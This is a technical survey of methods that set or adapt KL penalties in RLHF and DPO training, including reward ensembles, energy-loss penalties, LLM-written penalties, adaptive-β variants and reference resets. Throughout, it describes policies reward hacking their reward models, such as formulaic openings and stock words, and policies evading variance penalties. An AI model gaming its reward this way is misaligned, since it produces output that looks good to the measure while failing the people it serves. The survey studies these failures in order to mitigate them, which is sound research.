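Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule that would make λ adapt whenever β does. They let an adversary lower the reward, at a cost of β times the KL divergence between the adversary's reward distribution and the believed one. The worst case is an effective reward of

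−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where the average is over the believed distribution of rewards for one response. A very large β gives the mean, and a β near zero gives the lowest possible reward. If the distribution is normal, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so λ = 1/(2β). Halving β should then double the uncertainty penalty.

In practice the rule is hard to apply. It implies λβ = 0.5 regardless of the scale of the rewards, but Coste and colleagues' combination of λ = 0.1 and β = 0.01 gives 0.001, 500 times smaller. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a tuned λ may be making up for badly calibrated variances. They also use the same β for the policy and the adversary only for simplicity. Another problem is that a variance estimated from five models has a relative error of about 71%, even for normally distributed rewards. If the errors are heavy-tailed, Hahami and colleagues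 recommend using low quantiles instead.

All of these rules fail when the reward models share an error. If all five give C a score of 3, the variance is zero, the penalty disappears and the best true reward in the example falls back to 0.20. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles did not prevent several kinds of reward hacking, because their members shared errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalized better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, like those of Coste and colleagues, but their members still had some errors in common.

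Disagreement rises as a policy exploits the reward models. When Coste and colleagues optimized the models' mean reward, the variance grew to about 2.5 times its initial value with noisy labels and almost 3 times with clean ones. They did not test whether the variance rose before gold reward fell. With noisy labels and a variance penalty, the variance grew by only about 20%, partly because the policy had been trained to avoid it. Low disagreement is weaker evidence of accuracy after such training, since responses that all the models overrate equally incur no penalty.

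The method has also done badly in at least one later test. Ono and colleagues tried the variance penalty with three reward models on Reddit summaries. The policy's win rate was only about 6%, against 60% for their own reweighting method. Three is a small ensemble, and Coste and colleagues had found a noticeable gap between three and four members. But using larger reward models did not help, which suggests that the models shared errors.

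An ensemble of five also needs five times the reward-model training and scoring. Coste and colleagues consider the extra fine-tuning compute relatively small, whereas *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calls the overhead prohibitive for large models. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) avoids most of this overhead by using one model that predicts a distribution of rewards. It estimates uncertainty by comparing each response's distribution with those of recent responses, then subtracts a fixed multiple of that estimate. Because the recent responses come from the policy, they change as the policy does, and the estimate could miss a slow shift that affects every response.

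### A penalty on the policy's internal activity

Signals from inside the policy, such as energy loss or the gradient norm, need no extra reward models. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines energy loss as the sum of the absolute values of the activations entering a language model's last layer, minus the same sum for the activations leaving it, averaged over the tokens of a response. Energy loss rose gradually during PPO training in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and it rose most in responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking.

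Their method, EPPO, subtracts from the reward

η |E(policy) − E(fine-tuned starting model)|,

where E is the energy loss for the same prompt. The coefficient η is constant within a run. Miao and colleagues chose it from eight values between 5 and 40, with 35 best for dialogue and 25 for summaries. They had no gold reward model, so GPT-4 compared EPPO's responses with those of PPO at five KL coefficients, using a Llama3-8B policy.

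| KL coefficient of the PPO opponent | Dialogue: EPPO wins / ties / loses | Summaries: EPPO wins / ties / loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 65% / 19% / 16% | 64% / 23% / 13% |
| 0.001 | 56% / 27% / 17% | 63% / 22% / 15% |
| 0.01 | 51% / 29% / 20% | 61% / 23% / 16% |
| 0.1 | 58% / 24% / 18% | 57% / 25% / 18% |
| 0.5 | 60% / 23% / 17% | 63% / 23% / 14% |

EPPO won more than twice as often as it lost against every value of β tested, and human judges gave similar results against the best-tuned penalty, so a poor choice of β is unlikely to explain its lead. EPPO also beat ensembles of five reward models. On dialogue, it won 45% of comparisons and lost 23% against the ensemble that used the lowest of the five scores. Without results at equal divergence, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from a higher frontier, but the wins across a wide range of β make it likely that the frontier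 improved somewhat.

The theory is less convincing than the measured link between energy loss and hacking. Miao and colleagues argue that a higher energy loss limits how much a response can depend on its prompt, but their theorem supports this only while the loss stays below a threshold. The proof also assumes that a probability density never exceeds 1, which is false for a layer whose output is fully determined by its input.

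Energy loss rises throughout training, even while responses are still improving, and Miao and colleagues do not give a level at which quality begins to fall. A developer would therefore need to calibrate it before using it as an alarm. Measuring it takes little extra compute, because the policy computes these activations anyway and the starting model's values can be stored in advance. *InfoRM* (2024) provides another warning sign by training a reward model to discard information irrelevant to preferences. Hacked responses then tend to be outliers in the reward model's internal representation.

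### Penalties written during training

A variance or an activation norm does not identify what the policy is doing wrong. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, have a language model read the policy's responses and describe the bad habits that the reward model seems to favor. Their method, Dynalize, trains on

r(y) − λ × (number of active penalties that y triggers),

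with λ fixed at 0.5. Every five steps, a large model called GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent responses, two to each of 16 prompts, along with their scores. It can propose a new penalty if it finds the same flaw in high-scoring responses to at least two prompts. A second check rejects proposals that duplicate an existing penalty, and at most one new penalty joins the list each time. A smaller model then checks every training response against the list. Penalties that no sampled response triggers any more drop out.

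A response that scores 1.4 but triggers two penalties gets 0.4, and ranks below one that scores 0.9 and triggers none. The coefficient stays constant while the definition of what it penalizes changes.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps each on mental health counseling and story writing. They estimated true quality using outside benchmarks scored by a language model.

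| Training reward | Counseling: peak | Counseling: steps 150–200 | Stories: peak | Stories: steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Counseling scores range from 1 to 6 and story scores from 0 to 100. On both tasks, Dynalize's final score was higher than that of the best checkpoint from ordinary training, so even perfect early stopping of those runs would not have matched it. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, which could have favored Dynalize, but the counseling gap was at least as large with two other judges. The comparison's main weakness is that it uses one training run per method for each task.

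The habits were easy to recognize. Without penalties, training led the policy to begin about 60% of counseling replies with "Okay" and to use the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the prompt. Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the reward model by adding about 15,000 preference pairs that targeted the counseling habits. The reward model's accuracy on test data barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and the policy still hacked it, mostly in new ways.

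Dynalize can detect a habit only after it appears. The share of responses that began with "Okay" grew just as fast as in ordinary training until a penalty covered it. Detection can still be early enough, since a habit may be harmless in a few responses and damaging only once it spreads. Dynalize also needs more compute than the other signals. With 512 responses per step, a 200-step run needs about 102,000 checks by a judge as large as the policy, plus 40 calls to GLM 5.2.

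### Different KL weights for prompts, responses and tokens

The same signals could also be used to change the KL coefficient itself, but only on prompts where the reward looks unreliable. Suppose half of all prompts resemble the three-response example and, for the other half, the proxy is correct about all three responses. A coefficient of 0.4 on every prompt gives an average true reward of 0.54 at an average divergence of 2.9 nats. Using 0.8 for the first half and 0.3 for the second raises the average true reward to 1.44 at the same average divergence, because more of the divergence occurs on prompts where the proxy is right.

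Coefficients can also differ between responses to the same prompt. If the penalty is part of the reward, as in PPO, and response y has its own coefficient β(y), training settles at

π(y) = ρ(y) exp((r(y) − c)/β(y)),

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-response example, giving C ten times the coefficient of A and B raises the true reward at 0.21 nats from 0.20 to 0.33. No common β can do this. But the gain depends on knowing that C is the suspect response, so it requires a signal about the reward model's errors.

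Few methods seem to set KL weights from such a signal, apart from DPO variants that choose β for each preference pair. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes one for image generation called GARDO, which penalizes samples whose reward is highly uncertain and updates the reference model. For language models, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* changes the advantages instead of the KL coefficient. GRPO treats every score in a group as equally reliable, so a response with a high but doubtful score gets a large advantage. The paper's method gives such advantages less weight, which limits the damage from each update.

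Most recent work on individual tokens uses entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. *MGE-PO* (2026), a method for mathematical reasoning, multiplies each token's KL penalty by

w = 1 + 0.2(1 − H/H̄),

where H is the entropy at that token and H̄ is the average. Negative weights become zero. A token with no entropy has a weight of 1.2, an average token 1 and a token with three times the average entropy 0.6. The penalty thus restrains the policy more where it is nearly certain and leaves it freer where it is choosing between alternatives. The coefficient of 0.2 is fixed, and the weights follow the policy's entropy during training.

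*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also restrains low-entropy tokens, with a coefficient that depends on how each token's log-probability varies with its advantage. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) instead weakens the penalty wherever the original pretrained model was unsure. On addition problems, this gave higher accuracy than a standard KL penalty.

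These weights need almost no extra computation, because training already computes the probabilities they use. But entropy is only loosely related to reward error. A habit such as opening every reply with "Okay" would lower the entropy of the first token and so increase the penalty on it, by at most 20% in *MGE-PO*. The final digit of a correct sum can have equally low entropy, and would then get the same increase. We also can't tell from accuracy on mathematics whether entropy weights reduce overoptimization of a learned reward.

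## Changing β in direct preference optimization

Most of the warning signs of overoptimization in RLHF come from scoring responses that the policy generates during training. DPO does not generate responses during training and has no separate reward model, so the methods in this section adjust β using quantities computed from the preference pairs.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, showed that DPO overoptimizes much as RLHF does. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, for one pass through the data. Each model size went through training with seven values of β and three different losses. Write Δ for the amount by which training has widened the log-probability gap between the preferred response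 and the other one:

Δ = log(π(y₁)/ρ(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/ρ(y₂)).

The losses are −log σ(βΔ) for DPO, (βΔ − 1)² for IPO and max(0, 1 − βΔ) for SLiC. Here Δ is the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's for the preferred response, minus the same quantity for the rejected response. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

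With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Policies allowed to move far from the reference model peaked after only a quarter of the data, then declined while their divergence kept rising. No preference pair had been repeated by that point, so memorizing repeated examples can't explain the decline. The smallest model reached the highest divergences and began to decline almost at once. IPO kept the divergence lower than the other two losses did, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no overoptimization.

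Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO, R = d(a − b log d), also fitted these win rates. For a given model size and loss, one curve fitted runs with different values of β, so β seems mostly to have set where each run fell on that curve. The test could have missed small differences, since a win rate near 50% on 256 prompts has a standard error of about three percentage points. Penalizing response length did change the curve, but the policies still overoptimized.

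Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs predicted the win rate. A developer watching only those two metrics would therefore not have noticed when the win rate peaked.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to responses missing from the dataset. Whatever the value of β, the loss can be at its minimum while the policy gives much of its probability to a response that no labeler has compared, as in the earlier example with a single label.

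### How β affects a preference pair

β determines both how far DPO tries to separate two responses and how strongly it pushes them apart. Suppose labelers would choose y₁ over y₂ with probability p. The derivative of the pair's average loss with respect to Δ is

β(σ(βΔ) − p),

which is zero when σ(βΔ) = p. Under the Bradley–Terry model, p is σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), so the loss is lowest at

Δ = (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

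A smaller β therefore leads to a larger final gap. But β also multiplies the whole derivative, so a smaller β makes each step of plain gradient descent smaller.

The table shows one pair with a reward gap of 1, for which p is 73%. The amount of training is the learning rate times the number of steps, scaled so that one unit would raise Δ by 1 if the derivative stayed at −1.

| Amount of training | Δ at β = 0.1 | Δ at β = 0.01 |
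|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 8.8 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 88 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 100 |

At first the policy with the larger β moves farther. The policy with the smaller β overtakes it after about 4,600 units and ends up ten times as far away. Papers that attribute drift to a high β can therefore be right about short training, while those that attribute it to a low β can be right about long training.

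Most datasets have only one label per pair, which amounts to p = 1. The loss then has no minimum at any finite Δ, and the gap grows until the gradient becomes too small to matter. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, models this by assuming that training on a pair effectively stops when the derivative shrinks to some tolerance τ. Setting βσ(−βΔ) = τ gives

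Δ = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1).

For β below 2τ, the gradient is too small from the start, so the policy barely moves. The final gap is largest near β = 4.6τ and shrinks as β increases further.

Kruzhilov found this pattern in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. At β = 0.0005, the policy stayed close to the reference model. The divergence reached 0.83 nats per token at β = 0.002 but only 0.54 at β = 0.01. With τ set to 0.0006, the formula predicts a Δ 1.54 times as large at β = 0.002 as at β = 0.01, which matches the ratio of the two divergences. This match is weaker evidence for the formula than it seems, because the estimate of τ came from the same runs.

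Most developers use Adam or a similar optimizer, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *RePO* that this largely cancels a constant factor such as β. Policies with different values of β then start changing at about the same speed, and the one with the lower β keeps changing for longer. The usual advice that a low β permits more drift is therefore a good guide with Adam, although Kruzhilov still saw training slow down at very small β.

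Adam does not cancel a β that varies between pairs, because it averages over many of them. A pair with a higher β than the others keeps its larger gradient. For a single-label pair, the gradient scales with βσ(−βΔ). Raising β increases this factor as long as βΔ is below 1.28, the value at which the implicit reward gives the preferred response a 78% probability of winning. Above that value, raising β decreases it. A rule that raises β on a pair can therefore speed up learning or slow it down, depending on how well the policy already separates the two responses.

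Runs at different β are also hard to compare by their loss, which depends only on the product βΔ. Kruzhilov trained one policy with β = 0.01 and another with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three and their win rates on a chatbot benchmark by about 14 percentage points. Dividing the loss by β removes the factor in front of the gradient and leaves the optimum unchanged, so β controls only the final gap. Kruzhilov proposes this change to make tuning clearer and does not claim it produces better policies than well-tuned DPO.

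Notation causes further confusion. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) define β as the inverse of the KL coefficient and soon afterwards use it as the coefficient itself. They also describe a problem that changing β can only delay. Suppose the reference model favors the wrong response by 3 nats, and training has reduced this to 1. The policy still prefers the wrong response, but Δ, its improvement over the reference, is already 2, and at β = 1 the gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. The paper proposes treating the reference model as neutral on pairs where it favors the wrong response.

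### A coefficient for each batch

In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) argue that the best β depends on the preference data. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's HH dataset of human preferences about dialogue, in which the two responses in a pair are often similar in quality. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate from 42% to 33%. They then replaced the rejected responses with text from a small Pythia model, which made the two responses in each pair easier to tell apart. With this data, raising β improved the win rate.

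Their algorithm measures how well the policy separates each pair by the implicit reward gap M = β₀Δ, where β₀ is a base coefficient, usually 0.1. It keeps moving averages of the mean and standard deviation of M across batches. For each new batch, it samples 80% of the pairs, favoring those whose gap is close to the moving mean M₀. This tends to remove pairs with unusually large gaps, which have little left to teach, and pairs with very negative gaps, which may have the wrong label. Every remaining pair in the batch gets the coefficient

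β = β₀[1 + α(mean of M − M₀)],

where α sets the strength of the adjustment. With α = 0.6, a batch whose average gap is 0.5 above M₀ raises β from 0.1 to 0.13.

In practice, β probably changes much less than that. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 1, the averages of random batches of 64 pairs have a standard deviation of 0.125, so β typically moves by about 8%. Because M₀ follows the average gap, β keeps returning to β₀ instead of rising or falling over the run.

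Wu and colleagues intend the higher β to weaken updates on pairs that are easy to tell apart. By the calculation above, it does so only for pairs with a gap of more than about 1.28, and it strengthens updates on all the others.

Tests of the method used the HH dataset and three sizes of Pythia model, and GPT-4 compared the policies' responses with the preferred responses in the test data.

| Method | 410 million parameters | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
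|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 26.2% | 42.8% | 51.5% |
| Adaptive β only | 27.2% | 43.5% | 55.2% |
| Adaptive β and filtering | 30.2% | 48.7% | 57.1% |

On the two smaller models, most of the gain came from filtering, and the adaptive coefficient alone added one percentage point or less. It contributed more on the largest model. The full method also raised the length-corrected win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 40.4% to 43.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares chatbot answers. Without the length correction, the gain was 0.8 points.

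Giving each pair its own β by the same formula worked badly. When 40% of the training pairs were the easy kind, the win rate was 29.2% with ordinary DPO, 34.9% with a β for each batch and 16.8% with a β for each pair. Setting β for each pair also spread the implicit reward gaps more widely, which suggests that it made outliers more extreme.

The paper reports win rates but no KL divergences, so it can't show whether β-DPO achieves a higher win rate than DPO at the same divergence. When the sampling temperature rose from 0 to 1, which makes responses more random, DPO's win rate dropped to 25% while β-DPO's was still 54%. This could be because the β-DPO policy had moved farther from the reference model and become more certain of its answers, which would make it less sensitive to temperature.

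### A coefficient for each pair

ε-DPO, which Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) introduced in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, estimates what the policy would look like at a slightly different β. It relies on the formula for the optimal policy, q, in which the log ratio to the reference model is r/β plus a constant. Reducing the coefficient to β/(1 + ε) multiplies that reward term by 1 + ε. For each token, the algorithm therefore approximates the lower-β policy by adding up

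(1 + ε) × (policy's scores) − ε × (reference model's scores)

and converting the result to probabilities. The scores are the raw outputs from which each model computes its next-token probabilities. Replacing ε with −ε gives the policy for the higher coefficient, β/(1 − ε). DPO needs both models' scores anyway, so the estimates require no extra passes through either model.

The algorithm then computes log π(y₁) − log π(y₂) for each pair under the lower-β, current and higher-β policies. If this gap grows steadily as β falls, the pair gets the lower β for the current update. If the gap grows steadily as β rises, the pair gets the higher β. Otherwise, the pair keeps the current β. The average β in the batch becomes the starting β for the next update.

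For a small ε, the test reduces to a simple comparison. Let K₁ and K₂ be the KL divergences between the policy and the reference model at each token position, summed over y₁ and y₂. The pair gets the lower β if

Δ > K₁ − K₂,

and the higher β if Δ is smaller than K₁ − K₂. When K₁ and K₂ are similar, β falls on pairs where training has already moved the policy toward the preferred response, and rises on pairs where it has moved the other way. Lee and colleagues confirmed that the pairs with a higher β had smaller implicit reward gaps on average. Their rule is thus nearly the opposite of β-DPO's, and it pushes harder on the pairs that the policy finds confusing.

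Adjusting β for each pair also changes the average β over the course of training. If ε is 0.01, and 70% of pairs get the lower coefficient while 30% get the higher one, the average β falls by 0.4% per update and more than halves in 200 updates. Lee and colleagues found that a larger ε made both the divergence and the benchmark score rise faster. Training with the same falling β on every pair would show how much of the improvement depends on treating pairs differently.

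The next table compares the methods on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Arena-Hard is a second chatbot benchmark, with more difficult prompts.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| β-DPO | 43.4% | 38.2% | not reported |
| ε-DPO | 46.4% | 44.9% | 36.7% |

The figures for DPO and β-DPO come from earlier papers, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, ε-DPO raised the length-corrected score from 26.8% to 35.6% but the Arena-Hard score only from 16.3% to 17.2%.

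Lee and colleagues also plotted performance against KL divergence, which the β-DPO and DualLoop-DPO papers do not. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on HH at β = 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, and scored the responses with PairRM, a small ranking model. ε-DPO's best win rate was higher than DPO's. At equal divergence, ε-DPO also beat TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during training. This is the best evidence so far that an adaptive β can raise the frontier in DPO, but it is limited because DPO's true peak could lie between two of the four β values and PairRM is a weak substitute for gold reward.

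Making larger updates on confusing pairs is risky when labels are noisy. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong, the policy ranks 80% of pairs correctly, and these errors are independent. The policy then disagrees with the label on 32% of pairs, and the label is wrong in half of those cases. A rule that emphasizes disagreements would therefore emphasize a set of pairs with 50% wrong labels, compared with 20% in the full dataset. Wu and colleagues found some evidence of this problem. Removing the 20% of pairs with the largest gradients, which were the pairs the policy separated least, improved the win rate more than removing the 20% with the smallest.

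### An uncertainty loop and a KL target

DualLoop-DPO combines a fast response to uncertainty with a slower controller for the divergence. Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, sets the coefficient for each batch to

β = β_base(1 + 4H),

where H measures the entropy of the policy's predictions on that batch. If H is 0.5, β is three times its base value. The higher coefficient is meant to strengthen learning on batches where the policy is uncertain. The slow loop adjusts the base:

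β_base ← β_base exp(0.01 × (KL − target)/target).

The loop compares a moving average of the KL divergence with a target of 0.04. It leaves β_base unchanged while the average is within 10% of the target. When the average is 0.06, for example, β_base rises by 0.5% per step. The loop also keeps β_base between 0.05 and 2. It closely resembles Ziegler and colleagues' controller.

The two loops rest on conflicting assumptions. Chai argues that a high β amplifies updates and causes drift, and the fast loop uses this effect. But the slow loop raises β when drift is too high. If most pairs still have gaps below 1.28, as is likely early in training, raising β would strengthen the updates and could increase the drift. The effect would be weaker with Adam, but Chai doesn't name the optimizer.

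Chai tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with about 300 preference pairs, 120 training steps and one random seed. Two language models judged responses to 200 prompts, and DualLoop-DPO won 86% of comparisons against a fixed β of 0.2. Against β-DPO it won 91% according to GPT-4o-mini but 64% according to Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the results against ε-DPO were almost the same. Chai calculated confidence intervals of about three points either way, treating the two judges' verdicts on the same prompt as independent. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs, which can't be measured with a single seed.

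Chai tried fixed β values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and the highest did best, so a higher one might have done better. Either loop could raise β above 0.2. β_base starts at 0.1, and the fast loop more than doubles it whenever H is above 0.25. If the divergence stayed at twice the target, the slow loop would raise β_base by 1% per step, which more than triples it over 120 steps. The advantage could therefore come from a higher average β rather than from adapting β. Removing the fast loop lowered the win rate only from 86% to 80%, so most of the advantage did not depend on that loop.

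On safety prompts, DualLoop-DPO won only 30.5% of comparisons with the model before preference training, although it beat the other DPO policies. The controller measures KL divergence throughout, but the paper reports only final win rates, so it doesn't show whether the method produced better responses at the same divergence.

### Recommendation and newer methods

An adaptive rule that helps in dialogue may not help elsewhere. In *DynamicPO*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train language models to recommend music, books and games. Each training example contains one item the user chose and 15 the user did not. Their method first selects the rejected items that are hardest for the policy to distinguish from the chosen one. Adding β-DPO's rule at this stage lowered performance by 0.32%.

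Their own rule gives each selected item a separate coefficient:

β = β₀[1 + 0.5 tanh((a − b − 6)/(|a| + |b|))].

The variable a is how much higher the policy's log-probability is for the chosen item than for the selected item, and b is how much higher it is for the selected item than for the average easy item. When a = 1 and b = 5, the selected item is hard to reject, and β falls to 0.53β₀. When a = 12 and b = 1, the selected item is easy to reject, and β rises to 1.18β₀.

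Selecting the items raised accuracy far more than changing β did. On the music data, the model picked the right item out of 21 in 58.5% of cases with the original method, 65.9% with selection alone, and 66.6% with both selection and the adaptive β. When Hu and colleagues repeated the full method on different hardware, it scored 67.5%, a larger change than the adaptive β had made. The 0.32% loss from β-DPO's rule is similarly small, so it shows that the rule didn't help in this setting but is little evidence that it does harm. Hu and colleagues measured only recommendation accuracy, not KL divergence.

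Several newer methods set β in other ways. *SP²DPO* (2026) chooses a coefficient for each pair based on the pair's meaning and how reliable its label is. *MixDPO* (2026) treats β as a random variable because some people have stronger preferences than others. *Se-DPO* (2026) gives each token its own coefficient β_t and multiplies the token's log ratio by β/β_t when comparing the two responses, so a token with half the usual coefficient counts twice as much. Unlike a β set for the whole pair, per-token coefficients change which parts of a response training reinforces.

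*AdaDPO* (2026) balances the gradients from preferred and rejected responses. It reached a lower evaluation loss, a higher reward accuracy and a larger implicit reward gap than DPO at β = 0.05 and 0.01. Rafailov and colleagues found that loss and reward accuracy are poor indicators of response quality, so these measurements are weak evidence of an improvement.

Small differences between methods are also hard to interpret when results depend strongly on β. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) trained three 7-billion-parameter models at 13 values of β and placed extra values between 0.006 and 0.015 because early runs there had varied sharply with β and between random seeds. A method that happens to avoid such a region could look better than DPO with one fixed β even if it is no better than DPO with a well-chosen β.

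*GAW-PO* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a version that weights tokens according to their gradients, testing both at several values of β that stay constant during training. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, ordinary DPO did best near β = 0.02 and deteriorated sharply at lower values. With the token weights, scores kept improving down to β = 0.002, where they exceeded ordinary DPO's best result at any tested β. This suggests that changing what DPO reinforces can achieve more than tuning β alone.

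## Updating or resetting the reference model

Methods that adjust β change how strongly training pulls the policy toward a fixed reference model, but the reference model can also change during training. A reference reset replaces it with a copy of the current policy, and training continues. The measured divergence drops to zero, and the policy can move away again until the penalty stops it at a new point.

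### Why k rounds should equal one run with a weaker penalty

Suppose the reward stays the same and training reaches the exact optimum before each reset. The first round turns the initial model ρ into a policy proportional to ρ exp(r/β). This policy is the reference for the second round, which multiplies each probability by exp(r/β) again. After k rounds, the policy is proportional to

ρ exp(kr/β),

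which is the optimum of a single run from ρ with coefficient β/k. If the coefficient differs between rounds, the values of 1/β add up, so a round at β = 1 followed by a round at β = 0.5 equals one run at β = 1/3.

In the earlier three-response example, where the proxy overrates a rare response C, repeated rounds at β = 1 give these policies.

| Rounds at β = 1 | Equivalent single β | KL from that round's reference | KL from initial model | Proxy reward | True reward |
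|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 1.20 | 0.95 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 4.78 | 2.39 | −1.29 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 6.55 | 2.92 | −1.89 |

Two rounds at a safe coefficient produce exactly the same overoptimized policy as β = 0.5. In the fourth round, the divergence from the current reference falls to 0.19 nats because C already has most of the probability and little is left to shift to it. A developer who monitored only this divergence would think the run had stabilized.

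DPO behaves the same way. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each round widens the log-probability gap between two responses by their reward difference divided by β, so k rounds widen it by k times that amount.

The interval between resets also matters. Resetting the reference after every gradient step would make the policy and the reference identical each time the next gradient is computed. The penalty's gradient would then be zero, so the penalty would not limit the policy's total divergence over the run. With longer intervals, the policy moves away from the reference between resets, and the penalty can restrain that movement.

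According to this theory, resets only move the policy to a different point on the same curve, as a smaller β would. The theory assumes that every round converges, that the reward never changes and that the penalty has the usual optimum q. Real training can violate all three assumptions.

### Resets that keep a long run moving

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. Their recipe, ProRL ("prolonged reinforcement learning"), uses GRPO with a very small KL penalty (β = 0.0001), which helped keep the model's responses varied. They observed that the KL term may increasingly dominate the loss as training goes on, shrinking the updates. To address this, they introduced a hard reset, which replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy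 and clears the optimizer's record of past gradients.

ProRL reset the reference model and optimizer when validation scores fell or stopped improving, or when the divergence jumped, rather than on a fixed timetable. Training took eight consecutive runs and about 16,000 GPU-hours. When the first run was extended without a reset, its score on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. The second run began with a reset but kept the other settings the same, and validation scores rose again. Several later runs also introduced new data, a penalty for responses that never ended, more samples per prompt or a longer context. Only the second run therefore tests the reset without other changes, and even it can't separate the effect of the new reference model from that of the cleared optimizer. The final model improved on its starting point by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles, but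 there was no full-length run without resets to compare it with.

A large KL term in the loss is also weak evidence of a problem. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, so the reward part of the loss averages close to zero at the start of each batch, however much the policy still has to learn. The KL term can therefore be larger at almost any β. Whether it slows training depends on the relative sizes of the KL and reward gradients, which *Scaling Up RL* does not compare. If the KL gradient were too large, lowering β would also shrink it.

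*DeepSeek-R1* trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, setting β to 0.001 and replacing the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The run lasted 10,400 steps, or 26 rounds. If every round had converged, the overall KL constraint would have been equivalent to that of a single run with β ≈ 0.00004.

A newer method, from *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), depends much more on resets. It computes r(y) − β log(π(y)/ρ(y)) for each sampled response. This adjusted reward is the same for every response to a prompt exactly when the policy equals q, so the loss penalizes differences within a group. With a fixed reference, the policy has nothing more to learn once those differences disappear. The method's average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 32.96 with a fixed reference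 and 46.58 with periodic resets.

Zhang and Zhang also prove the β/k equivalence for exact rounds, which could explain much of their result. A program checked the answers, so moving farther from the initial model carried little risk of overoptimization, and the policy may have needed a weaker total restraint. The same applies to most of the training of the NVIDIA and DeepSeek models. These runs show that resets can prolong learning, but they can't show what happens when the reward is wrong.

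### Moving the reference model in DPO

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, updated the reference model in DPO, in IPO and in KTO, a method that learns from individual responses labeled good or bad. They call the DPO version TR-DPO, where TR stands for trust region. A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. A soft update blends the weights of the two networks after every step:

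reference ← α × policy + (1 − α) × reference.

They mostly used τ = 512 and α = 0.6 for Pythia models, and τ = 32 and α = 0.8 for Llama 3.

With α = 0.6, the reference weights are on average only two-thirds of a step old, so Δ, which measures how much the policy has widened the gap between two responses relative to the reference, stays close to zero. Every pair therefore keeps nearly the gradient weight it had at the start of training, even if the policy already separates the two responses well. A reference this recent does almost nothing to keep the policy near the initial model.

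Gorbatovski and colleagues motivate the updates with a side effect of DPO. The loss depends only on the gap between two responses, and in practice training often makes both of them less probable. The lost probability has to go to other responses, including some that the dataset does not cover. As training proceeds, the loss also flattens. Part of its curvature is proportional to

σ(βΔ)(1 − σ(βΔ)),

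which is 0.25 at the start, 0.045 at βΔ = 3 and 0.007 at βΔ = 5. The other part shrinks as well. The researchers suspect that training on such a flat loss cannot easily reverse a fall in the preferred response's probability. A reset returns Δ to zero and restores the curvature.

This explains why learning restarts after a reset, but not why the new updates would raise the preferred response's probability, since the loss still depends only on the gap. The researchers do have some evidence from a small artificial decision problem that Rafailov and colleagues had used. Over 100 runs, ordinary DPO moved probability to sequences outside the data, while both kinds of update reduced the probability of those sequences.

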